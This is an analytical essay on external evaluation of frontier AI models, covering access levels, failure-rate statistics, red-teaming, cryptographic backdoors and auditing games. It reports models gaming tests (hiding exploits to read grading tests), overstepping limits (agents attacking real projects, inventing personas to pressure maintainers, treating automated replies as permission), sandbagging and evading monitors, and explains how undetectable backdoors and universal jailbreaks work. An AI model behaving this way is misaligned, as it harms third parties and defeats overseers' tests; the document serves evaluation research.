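A review of documents can still expose a bad argument. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on the danger from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and how little detail they asked for, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding does not show that the risk was high.

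A model's weights contain no readable record of how the company trained it. Someone with the full weights of GPT-5 would have more ways to look for signs of hidden reasoning than METR had, but would still need records or honest staff to learn what OpenAI had rewarded. The weights also wouldn't show whether the company followed its own safety policy. METR expects this problem to grow. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. If a later model misbehaves less, evaluators will have to work out whether it has improved or has learned to evade the monitors. METR considers that impossible to validate in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because it "requires deep access to internal systems".

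More access and information help little if assessors don't have enough time to use them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

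### Evaluators inside the company

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a fairly modest role for outsiders. It called on each frontier developer to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

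The companies and the evaluators then had to settle who could publish what. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking a right to approve the full text of reports.

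Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to the pledge. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to its own risk assessors' access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish without approval, subject to redactions in areas such as customer data and model architecture. They may also state publicly whether they think a redaction was justified.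 UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR was then the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced arrangements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Transluce has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

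Mowshowitz argues that none of this amounts to an employee's access, because the engagements are short, OpenAI limits whom the assessors can talk to, and nobody has the job of checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones makes a similar complaint and notes that OpenAI described METR's task as "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The criticism is fair if the standard is Altman's pledge. But the assessors get far more than they would under AL1, including training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

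By late November the pledges had produced agreements and, at Anthropic, working access. METR's two deepest studies that autumn both began before the pledges. METR had finished its study of OpenAI's monitoring a month before them, and the public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's study of Anthropic's research began "well before" the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

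METR used OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5 as evidence it couldn't check. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI adds a new use for attestations, which is to clear information for publication. Apollo's staff may hear similar facts directly from OpenAI's researchers, but they can publish them only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo establishes them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

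## What a black-box result can and cannot prove

Even with good documents and plenty of time, an AL1 evaluator gets most of the evidence by sending prompts and reading answers. This kind of evidence is much better at proving danger than safety. If the chatbot answers one of the 200 chemical-weapons questions with a procedure that a chemist confirms would work, the claim that it won't help a novice is false, and deeper access wouldn't change that. But it may refuse all 200 questions and still answer the next one. Casper and colleagues make the general point that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

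A failure proves only that the behaviour exists in the version the evaluator tested. For instance, the refusals and filters that customers face may block a procedure that the helpful-only model provides.

### When a score is a lower bound

Capability scores have the same asymmetry. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks can solve at least those 60, and might solve more with a better prompt or scaffold. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon more than doubled when METR switched from OpenAI's scaffold to its own. Evaluators therefore treat a measured score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

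Passing a black-box test proves that a model has a capability only if the model used that capability to pass. A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about a quarter of them right. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions on one programming task to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. An evaluator who saw only the final marks would have credited it with writing a good program.

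METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Its three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (11, 71 and more than 270 hours) differ only in how it treated cheating attempts. METR normally marks them as failures, which gives 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). That would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

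The 11-hour estimate is the closest to a lower bound. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can only understate its programming ability. Given the confidence interval, a cautious reader would put the bound nearer 5 hours than 11. Even that depends on METR having caught the cheating, because every exploit it missed counts as a success. The 270-hour figure counts cheating as success, so it isn't a lower bound on programming ability at all. (Extracting hidden source code is a capability too, and an evaluator who is worried about hacking might want to count it.)

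Discarding the doubtful attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the 71-hour estimate is so uncertain. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator with the same access might get a different result. Choosing between the three estimates requires reading what the model did.

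### What clean trials show

When a test finds no failures, statistics can at least limit how common failures are. Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of prompts. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The chatbot's 200 refusals are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. If the true rate were any higher, 200 trials with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%.

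The table shows how slowly the bound falls. The last column gives the chance that the test would catch a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Chance of catching a 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 26% |
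| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 95% |

A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will fail about ten times in a million, and it is almost certain to fail at least once. Ten rude replies would be a nuisance, but ten working recipes for a nerve agent could be a catastrophe. Most users won't ask about nerve agents, though. If only 100 people do, and each asks once, the chance that any of them gets a recipe is about one in a thousand. The danger comes mostly from people who keep asking. Someone who automates the question and sends it 100,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a recipe.

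An AL1 evaluator could collect 300,000 short answers in 20 business days by sending 15,000 a day, but a chemist grading one answer a minute, eight hours a day, would need 625 days. The evaluator would therefore have to use a program to filter out the plain refusals, and any failures the program missed would weaken the bound on the failure rate. METR's automated monitor found no clear sandbagging in 789 attempts by GPT-5, which would put the sandbagging rate at no more than about 0.4% if the monitor missed nothing and the attempts were independent. If the monitor caught only 79% of cases, the limit would be nearly 0.5%. For tasks that take an agent hours, even 3,000 runs may be impractical.

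### UK AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

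UK AISI had asked for permissive conditions. The developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, and the agents had open internet access. UK AISI staff found the 19 actions by scanning transcripts automatically and having experts read them. They could do this from the agents' visible behaviour, without access to the models' internals.

Models acted outside the scope in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The rate varied widely between models. Seventeen of the out-of-scope actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. By subtraction, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. At that rate, an evaluator who ran Mythos 5 only ten times would have about a one-in-ten chance of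 seeing no out-of-scope actions.

These results do not show that the other five models are safer. Each had about nine runs, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5.

Even these intervals overstate the precision of the result, because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and it also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. UK AISI says that the 19 cases came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. If one run makes failure more likely in the next, 122 runs provide less information than 122 independent runs would.

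Ordinary question sets have a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose the 300 questions in a test are 30 questions, each phrased in ten ways, and the model treats all ten phrasings alike. The evaluator then has 30 trials rather than 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

The 8.2% also applies only to UK AISI's test. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. The agents had no explicit instructions about how to use the internet, and customers don't get these models in this configuration. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often customers' sessions would end in an attack on a third party. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

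The same problem makes a clean test less reassuring. The formula gives a failure rate for prompts like those in the test, but evaluators usually write their own prompts rather than drawing them at random from real use. Attackers make this worse because they read a refusal, change the wording and try again until something works. A phrasing that gets past the safeguards every time could be absent from 300,000 test prompts because only the attacker thought of it. The formula also doesn't account for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

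Finally, an evaluator may be wrong about which trials were clean. UK AISI noticed the July incident through general security monitoring rather than the evaluation. It has since scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic similarly searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic scanned those in August and found a fourth incident, from January.

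### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A test that records each answer only as clean or not clean discards information about near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast failures on a larger scale. For each prompt, they estimate an "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, that prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001.

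They turn each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Then they look at the tail, the few prompts with the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends it. To forecast the riskiest of 100,000 prompts, it uses the extended line to find the score that only one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, then converts that score back into a probability.

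They tried this on requests for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the tail. They care most about forecasts that are too low, since these give developers a false sense of security.

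This improves on counting clean answers, because an evaluator can use 1,000 prompts to predict a failure that would probably appear only among 50,000. But it is less useful at AL1, since most of the experiments read the probabilities directly from the model, which takes AL2 access. Jones and colleagues also estimated them by repeated sampling, with at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in all. An AL1 evaluator could do this on a smaller scale. But a prompt that works once in 10,000 tries will usually show no failures in 100, and the method needs about ten prompts with some failures to fit the line, so an evaluator testing a very well-behaved model might not have enough data to use it.

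Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, although they expect the method to work over larger ranges. They also assumed that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. The method therefore helps with the difference in scale between testing and real use, but not with attackers who search for prompts that cause failures.

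### Backdoors that no query can find

Black-box testing can fail however many queries the evaluator sends. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor from such testing in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model to approve or reject loans.

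The trick uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm adds a signature checker to the loan model and treats part of each application, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature. On ordinary applications, the check fails and the model behaves as it did before. When the firm wants a loan approved, it uses its key to adjust those digits so that the check succeeds and the checker overrides the model. Without the key, a tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original, which is computationally infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

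The theorem means that an AL1 evaluator can't use clean answers to rule out a backdoor planted by a competent, malicious developer or by someone who tampered with the model. It doesn't mean that any real model has such a backdoor, or that accidental failures are hard to find. Accidental failures, such as a chatbot learning dangerous chemistry from the internet, aren't hidden by cryptography.

The theorem is also a weaker argument for white-box access than it first appears. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who inspects the model, so an evaluator with the weights might notice it but still could not trigger it. But they also built backdoors, for special networks with a single hidden layer, that stay hidden from an evaluator with the full weights and the training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues,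 2026) has since extended that result to standard image classifiers. Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary training steps leave unchanged.

Cruder backdoors are easier to defend against. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. If the model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, a defender can learn it too by running the same training procedure on a similar set. The defender needs white-box access and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. An AL1 evaluator has neither, and white-box access alone doesn't supply the examples.

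Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, with cryptographic proofs that the trainer ran the agreed procedure. These proofs alone would not rule out some of the backdoors they constructed, which require the trainer to tamper only with the random numbers that start the training. Somebody would have to check those numbers too.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues published their argument in 2024, when outside evaluators typically got only a bare interface and a model card. AL1 also gives evaluators the chain of thought, helpful-only versions of the model and the ability to turn filters on and off. These additions address some of the paper's objections better than others.

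The filter switch and the helpful-only model largely resolve the objection that black-box access prevents evaluators from studying the parts of a system separately. But without the training data, evaluators still can't check whether it included the test questions, so a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers.

They also want evaluators to have fine-tuning access, because a little fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. A helpful-only version gives the evaluator much of what an attacker would gain from fine-tuning, but its value depends on how the developer made it. If the developer also trained the model to forget some chemistry, the helpful-only version may appear to lack that knowledge too, and only fine-tuning would show how easily it returns.

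Black-box results can mislead because the evaluator's choice of prompts shapes them, and because a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues mention systems that pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while their reasoning remains biased. Access to a helpful-only version does little to solve this problem, because that version may have the same flaw. The chain of thought may reveal biased reasoning behind an acceptable answer, and evaluators can further protect themselves by keeping their test questions private.

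They also distrust the reasons a model gives for its answers, since research has found that these often don't match how the model reached them. The chain of thought is more useful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes it while working on the answer. Still, an evaluator should use it only to find problems, not to rule them out. A model writing that it will fail a test on purpose is strong evidence of sandbagging, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence against it, which is why METR needed OpenAI's assertions about how it had trained GPT-5.

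Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing does little to help developers fix a flaw. Developers can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may not remove the cause. The filter switch helps somewhat, since it lets evaluators see which safeguard failed. This objection matters less for assurance, because an evaluator can establish that a model is dangerous without knowing how to repair it.

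AL1 does almost nothing to address the most basic objection Casper and colleagues raise, that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by testing a sample. With a helpful-only model, refusals can't hide a capability, but evaluators still have to think of the right question. Gradients would help with that search, but Casper and colleagues admit that gradient methods are harder to apply to text than to images, and that some of the most effective attacks on language models use human-written prompts. They recommend using both kinds of attack because each finds failures the other would miss.

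Their strongest claim for white-box access is that understanding a model's internal computations can provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, which black-box queries can't do. This is right in principle, but their examples of thorough understanding come from networks doing simple tasks. For now, a white-box evaluator can't prove that a leading model is free of a given failure either, but has more ways to look for it.

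## Finding vulnerabilities from the outside

A vulnerability is a repeatable way to make a system fail its safety requirements. If the chatbot reveals a step in making a nerve agent once, and nobody can get it to happen again, the evaluator has recorded a failure but can't say who could exploit it. A particular way of asking that gets the answer half the time is a vulnerability, because an attacker who fails can ask again.

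Black-box access is better suited to finding vulnerabilities than to most other safety work. Most attackers reach a chatbot through the same interface as everyone else, so an evaluator who sends prompts and reads answers has the same access they do. One confirmed success also proves that a vulnerability exists, and the developer can reproduce the attack, fix the safeguard and try the attack again.

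Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, complain that most black-box evaluation amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That is unfair to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and watch what the system does. They also class red-teaming as a black-box method and claim that it can reassure regulators and the public that nobody can easily manipulate the model. It is much harder to show that nobody can easily manipulate a model than to show that it has a single flaw.

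Evaluators and attackers don't always have the same access. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any separate monitors, so black-box testing understates what attackers can do. With a closed model, an AL1 evaluator has more access than attackers, because the evaluator has a helpful-only version and can turn off the filters. This allows useful comparisons, such as checking whether a recipe obtained from the customer version is as good as the one the model gives with no safeguards.

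### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the fullest public record of this kind of testing. AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. They found at least one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

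UK AISI compared how long it took experts to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI credits the improvement to layers of protection that companies had added, including safety training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for the jailbreaks that testers found.

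The comparison involves only one successful search per system, and search times depend partly on luck. A second team might have broken the stronger system in three hours or thirty. UK AISI also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't measure the danger directly, because the answers might be inaccurate or useless to a novice.

The seven hours also apply only to biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. UK AISI often found it much easier to get past the same model's safeguards on other subjects, so a developer's best result for biology is little evidence of how well its safeguards prevent cybercrime. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and even within a well-defended subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

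Public competitions bring in many more attackers, with more varied ideas, than an institute can employ. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI used one to test whether more capable models resist attack better. They measured how often human competitors' successful attacks worked on models of different capability. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concludes that a model's safeguards depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable new model is harder to break without having someone attack it.

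Expert hours may also be a poor measure of how hard a system will be to break in future. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an attacker can automate the search, seven hours of skilled labour is much less of an obstacle.

### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

In most of this work, testers try to get past the safeguards. UK AISI can also ask a developer to remove some of them and then watch what the model does. It did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026.

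The test concerned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. UK AISI ran it in a simulation, so the model could not harm any live system, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity. The attack targets were outside the scope of the task, but GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

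UK AISI then changed the prompt to explicitly confine the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

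OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of protection against cyber abuse: refusals the model learned in training, classifiers that run alongside it, and later detection of misuse. UK AISI tested the model with the classifiers off, which left the first layer in place. If the classifiers had been on and had blocked an attack, UK AISI would have learned that they worked on that occasion, but might not have learned how far the model would have gone. With them off, UK AISI could see that the model's training did not reliably stop it from attacking, so OpenAI's customers and everyone else depend more heavily on the other two layers.

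The 29.2% therefore measures the model, not the product OpenAI sells, whose safeguards are supposed to block this behaviour. It shows what could happen if a classifier missed the attack or somebody ran the model without one. UK AISI regards simulation awareness as the test's main limitation, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. UK AISI says only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

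Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If that guess is right, the difference between Astra and Sol is probably real, but seeing no attacks from GPT-5.5 in 48 runs would not rule out a true rate as high as about 6%, which is close to Sol's.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software-security company Socket, reports that in one of OpenAI's tests Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket criticises OpenAI for omitting the outside findings from its launch announcement, although OpenAI described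 them in the accompanying system card.

Both results can be correct because the tests used different tasks. UK AISI found with its own scenario that Astra could not be trusted to stay in scope, and it did not need the model's weights to find this. A reader who had only OpenAI's 0% might have concluded the opposite.

### What a search from outside misses

UK AISI says that information from earlier incidents helped it assess Astra. Evaluators already knew what to look for from the institute's own July incident, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The institute adds that a full assessment also requires finding kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, which it calls "an urgent and open technical question".

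Coverage is also a practical difficulty. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that expert red-teaming covers fewer subjects than automated tests because it takes so much human effort, and that testers usually try each scenario only once. It proposes starting with automated tests that last a few days, then bringing in human attackers, who can devise new strategies, if those tests find something worrying. This saves time, but experts may never examine a weakness that the automated tests miss. AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often this would happen.

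A successful attack also doesn't reveal why it worked. The filter switch can help show which of the chatbot's safeguards let a weapons recipe through, but the reason may lie in that filter's training data. A developer who doesn't know the reason may block that one question and leave similar ones unblocked. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from previous rounds, which is a sensible way to check that those jailbreaks still fail, but it can't show whether the fix addressed the cause.

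Explaining an agent's behaviour can take much longer than discovering it. On 23 October, almost three months after noticing the July attack, AISI published a blog post examining why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued it.

Some flaws are hard to find because they come from the interaction between two parts of a system, each of which looks safe on its own. A tester who doesn't know the parts exist has little reason to try them together.

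### Testers who knew the design

In July 2025, OpenAI asked the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to attack ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture, and the team later attacked the released product.

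CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. At first it thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product's design. On further analysis, it found a way around those protections by combining the two conventional software flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

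Finding this took people who understood both ordinary software security and AI agents, and who knew enough about the product to see how its parts worked together. A list of questions about dangerous subjects would not have exposed it. But OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the early access helped and how much the team's skill did, because nobody gave the same task to an equally skilled team that had only a customer account.

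UK AISI worked with OpenAI between May and August of that year on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI provided non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems, along with models that had their guardrails removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar relationship, which began with consultations and grew into ongoing tests of its systems at various stages of development. Testers who see a safeguard during development can find design flaws before the company has to fix them in a finished product.

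According to Charnock and colleagues, the two government bodies also received information about the safeguards' architecture, vulnerabilities the companies had already documented, content policies, and classifier scores. They had several versions of Anthropic's classifiers to compare.

Each detail helps with a different part of the search. The architecture shows which parts to test together. A record of known vulnerabilities keeps testers from rediscovering what the company already knew, and may point to related flaws it overlooked. Testers can use the content policy to check whether a filter failed to enforce a rule or the policy had no such rule. A score shows how close a blocked request came to getting through, whereas a customer sees only that the system blocked it.

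AL1 guarantees only the first of these four items. It leaves out known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' responses, and it doesn't mention content policies. Charnock and colleagues cite the collaborations as evidence for AL2, the next level up. But a company could share all four items without giving access to the model's weights or activations, so an evaluator with only black-box access could still do this kind of informed search.

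NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements as a result of research CAISI did with UK AISI. OpenAI also says the work strengthened safeguards in widely used products.

Informed testers are not in quite the same position as an attacker. If a team with the design documents breaks a filter in seven hours, an outsider might need 70. Informed testing is better for finding flaws to fix, while uninformed testing gives a better estimate of how hard the system is for a stranger to break. A developer who publishes how long testers took should also say what they knew.

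### Three ways to report that nobody got in

Suppose a company announces that external testers found no universal jailbreak in its chatbot. The testing could have involved five experts for a month or one person for an afternoon. Unless the company also reports how much effort went into the testing, the announcement gives readers almost no reason for confidence.

Now suppose the company says that five experts spent 40 hours each on the customer version, knew how the filters worked, and found no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons. Readers can compare those 200 hours with UK AISI's seven and conclude that the chatbot is probably harder to break than the systems of 2025. If the company held a public contest, readers would also want to know how many people took part seriously, how skilled they were, what the prize was and what counted as a win. For automated attacks, the measure equivalent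 to hours is computing power. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators of cyber skills need large budgets to see what recent models can do, according to a post on AISI's blog.

Even a detailed statement of effort describes only a search that found nothing. To make the stronger claim that the chatbot is robust against a particular attacker, such as a novice with a customer account and a month to spare, the company must show that the test covered what that attacker could do. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like its expert's, but it hasn't measured this. A novice also doesn't have to develop an attack if an expert has already published a method, and the attack that broke a system in 10 minutes used a published method.

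The definition of the attacker has to include the attacker's tools, which are changing quickly. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against intrusion with help from the security company SpecterOps. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

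An evaluator who had only Sol could have accurately reported that a leading AI model had attacked the network repeatedly and never got in, even though the network was robust only against Sol and not against AI attackers in general.

The later successes also have limits. The models ran without safeguards, no staff were watching the network for intruders, and a router misconfiguration gave the attackers a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

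## Hidden behaviour and models that recognise a test

An evaluator who tries to jailbreak a chatbot knows the attempt has worked when the chatbot answers a question it should refuse. A hidden behaviour is harder to look for because the evaluator doesn't know what it is, or whether the model has one at all. For example, a model might slant its policy advice towards one country, or cheat on programming tasks, and deny it when asked.

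Researchers study this problem with auditing games. They train a behaviour into a model, train the model not to admit to it, and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can measure how often auditors with different kinds of access find it, which nobody can do with a commercial model.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to aim for high scores from the system that grades its answers, rather than for good answers (reward hacking), and to conceal this. In 2025, they gave the model to four teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. The fourth reportedly had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

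This is limited evidence for deeper access, because it is one failure by one team. The team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, so we can't tell which it needed. If the training data gave the objective away, the weights alone might not have helped.

Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because skilled auditors are scarce and can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run the game more than 11,000 times.

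### Fifty-six models with a secret

AuditBench trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. AuditBench planted each behaviour in two ways, either with thousands of conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. It then used two methods to train the models not to confess, a milder one and a stronger one that also penalised confessions. The combinations make 56 models.

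The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools were all black-box, and each raised the success rate above 50%. In prefilling (51.6%), the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling (53.2%), the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion (58.0%), the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. A model that has learned to keep a secret in its role as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

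These tools helped only when a second AI model supplied a wide variety of inputs. When the agent had to think of its own inputs, it did no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

The white-box tools did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five, including sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can label, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest targets, which were trained on invented documents and less strongly trained against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, cut the agent's overall success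 rate to 22.3% because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

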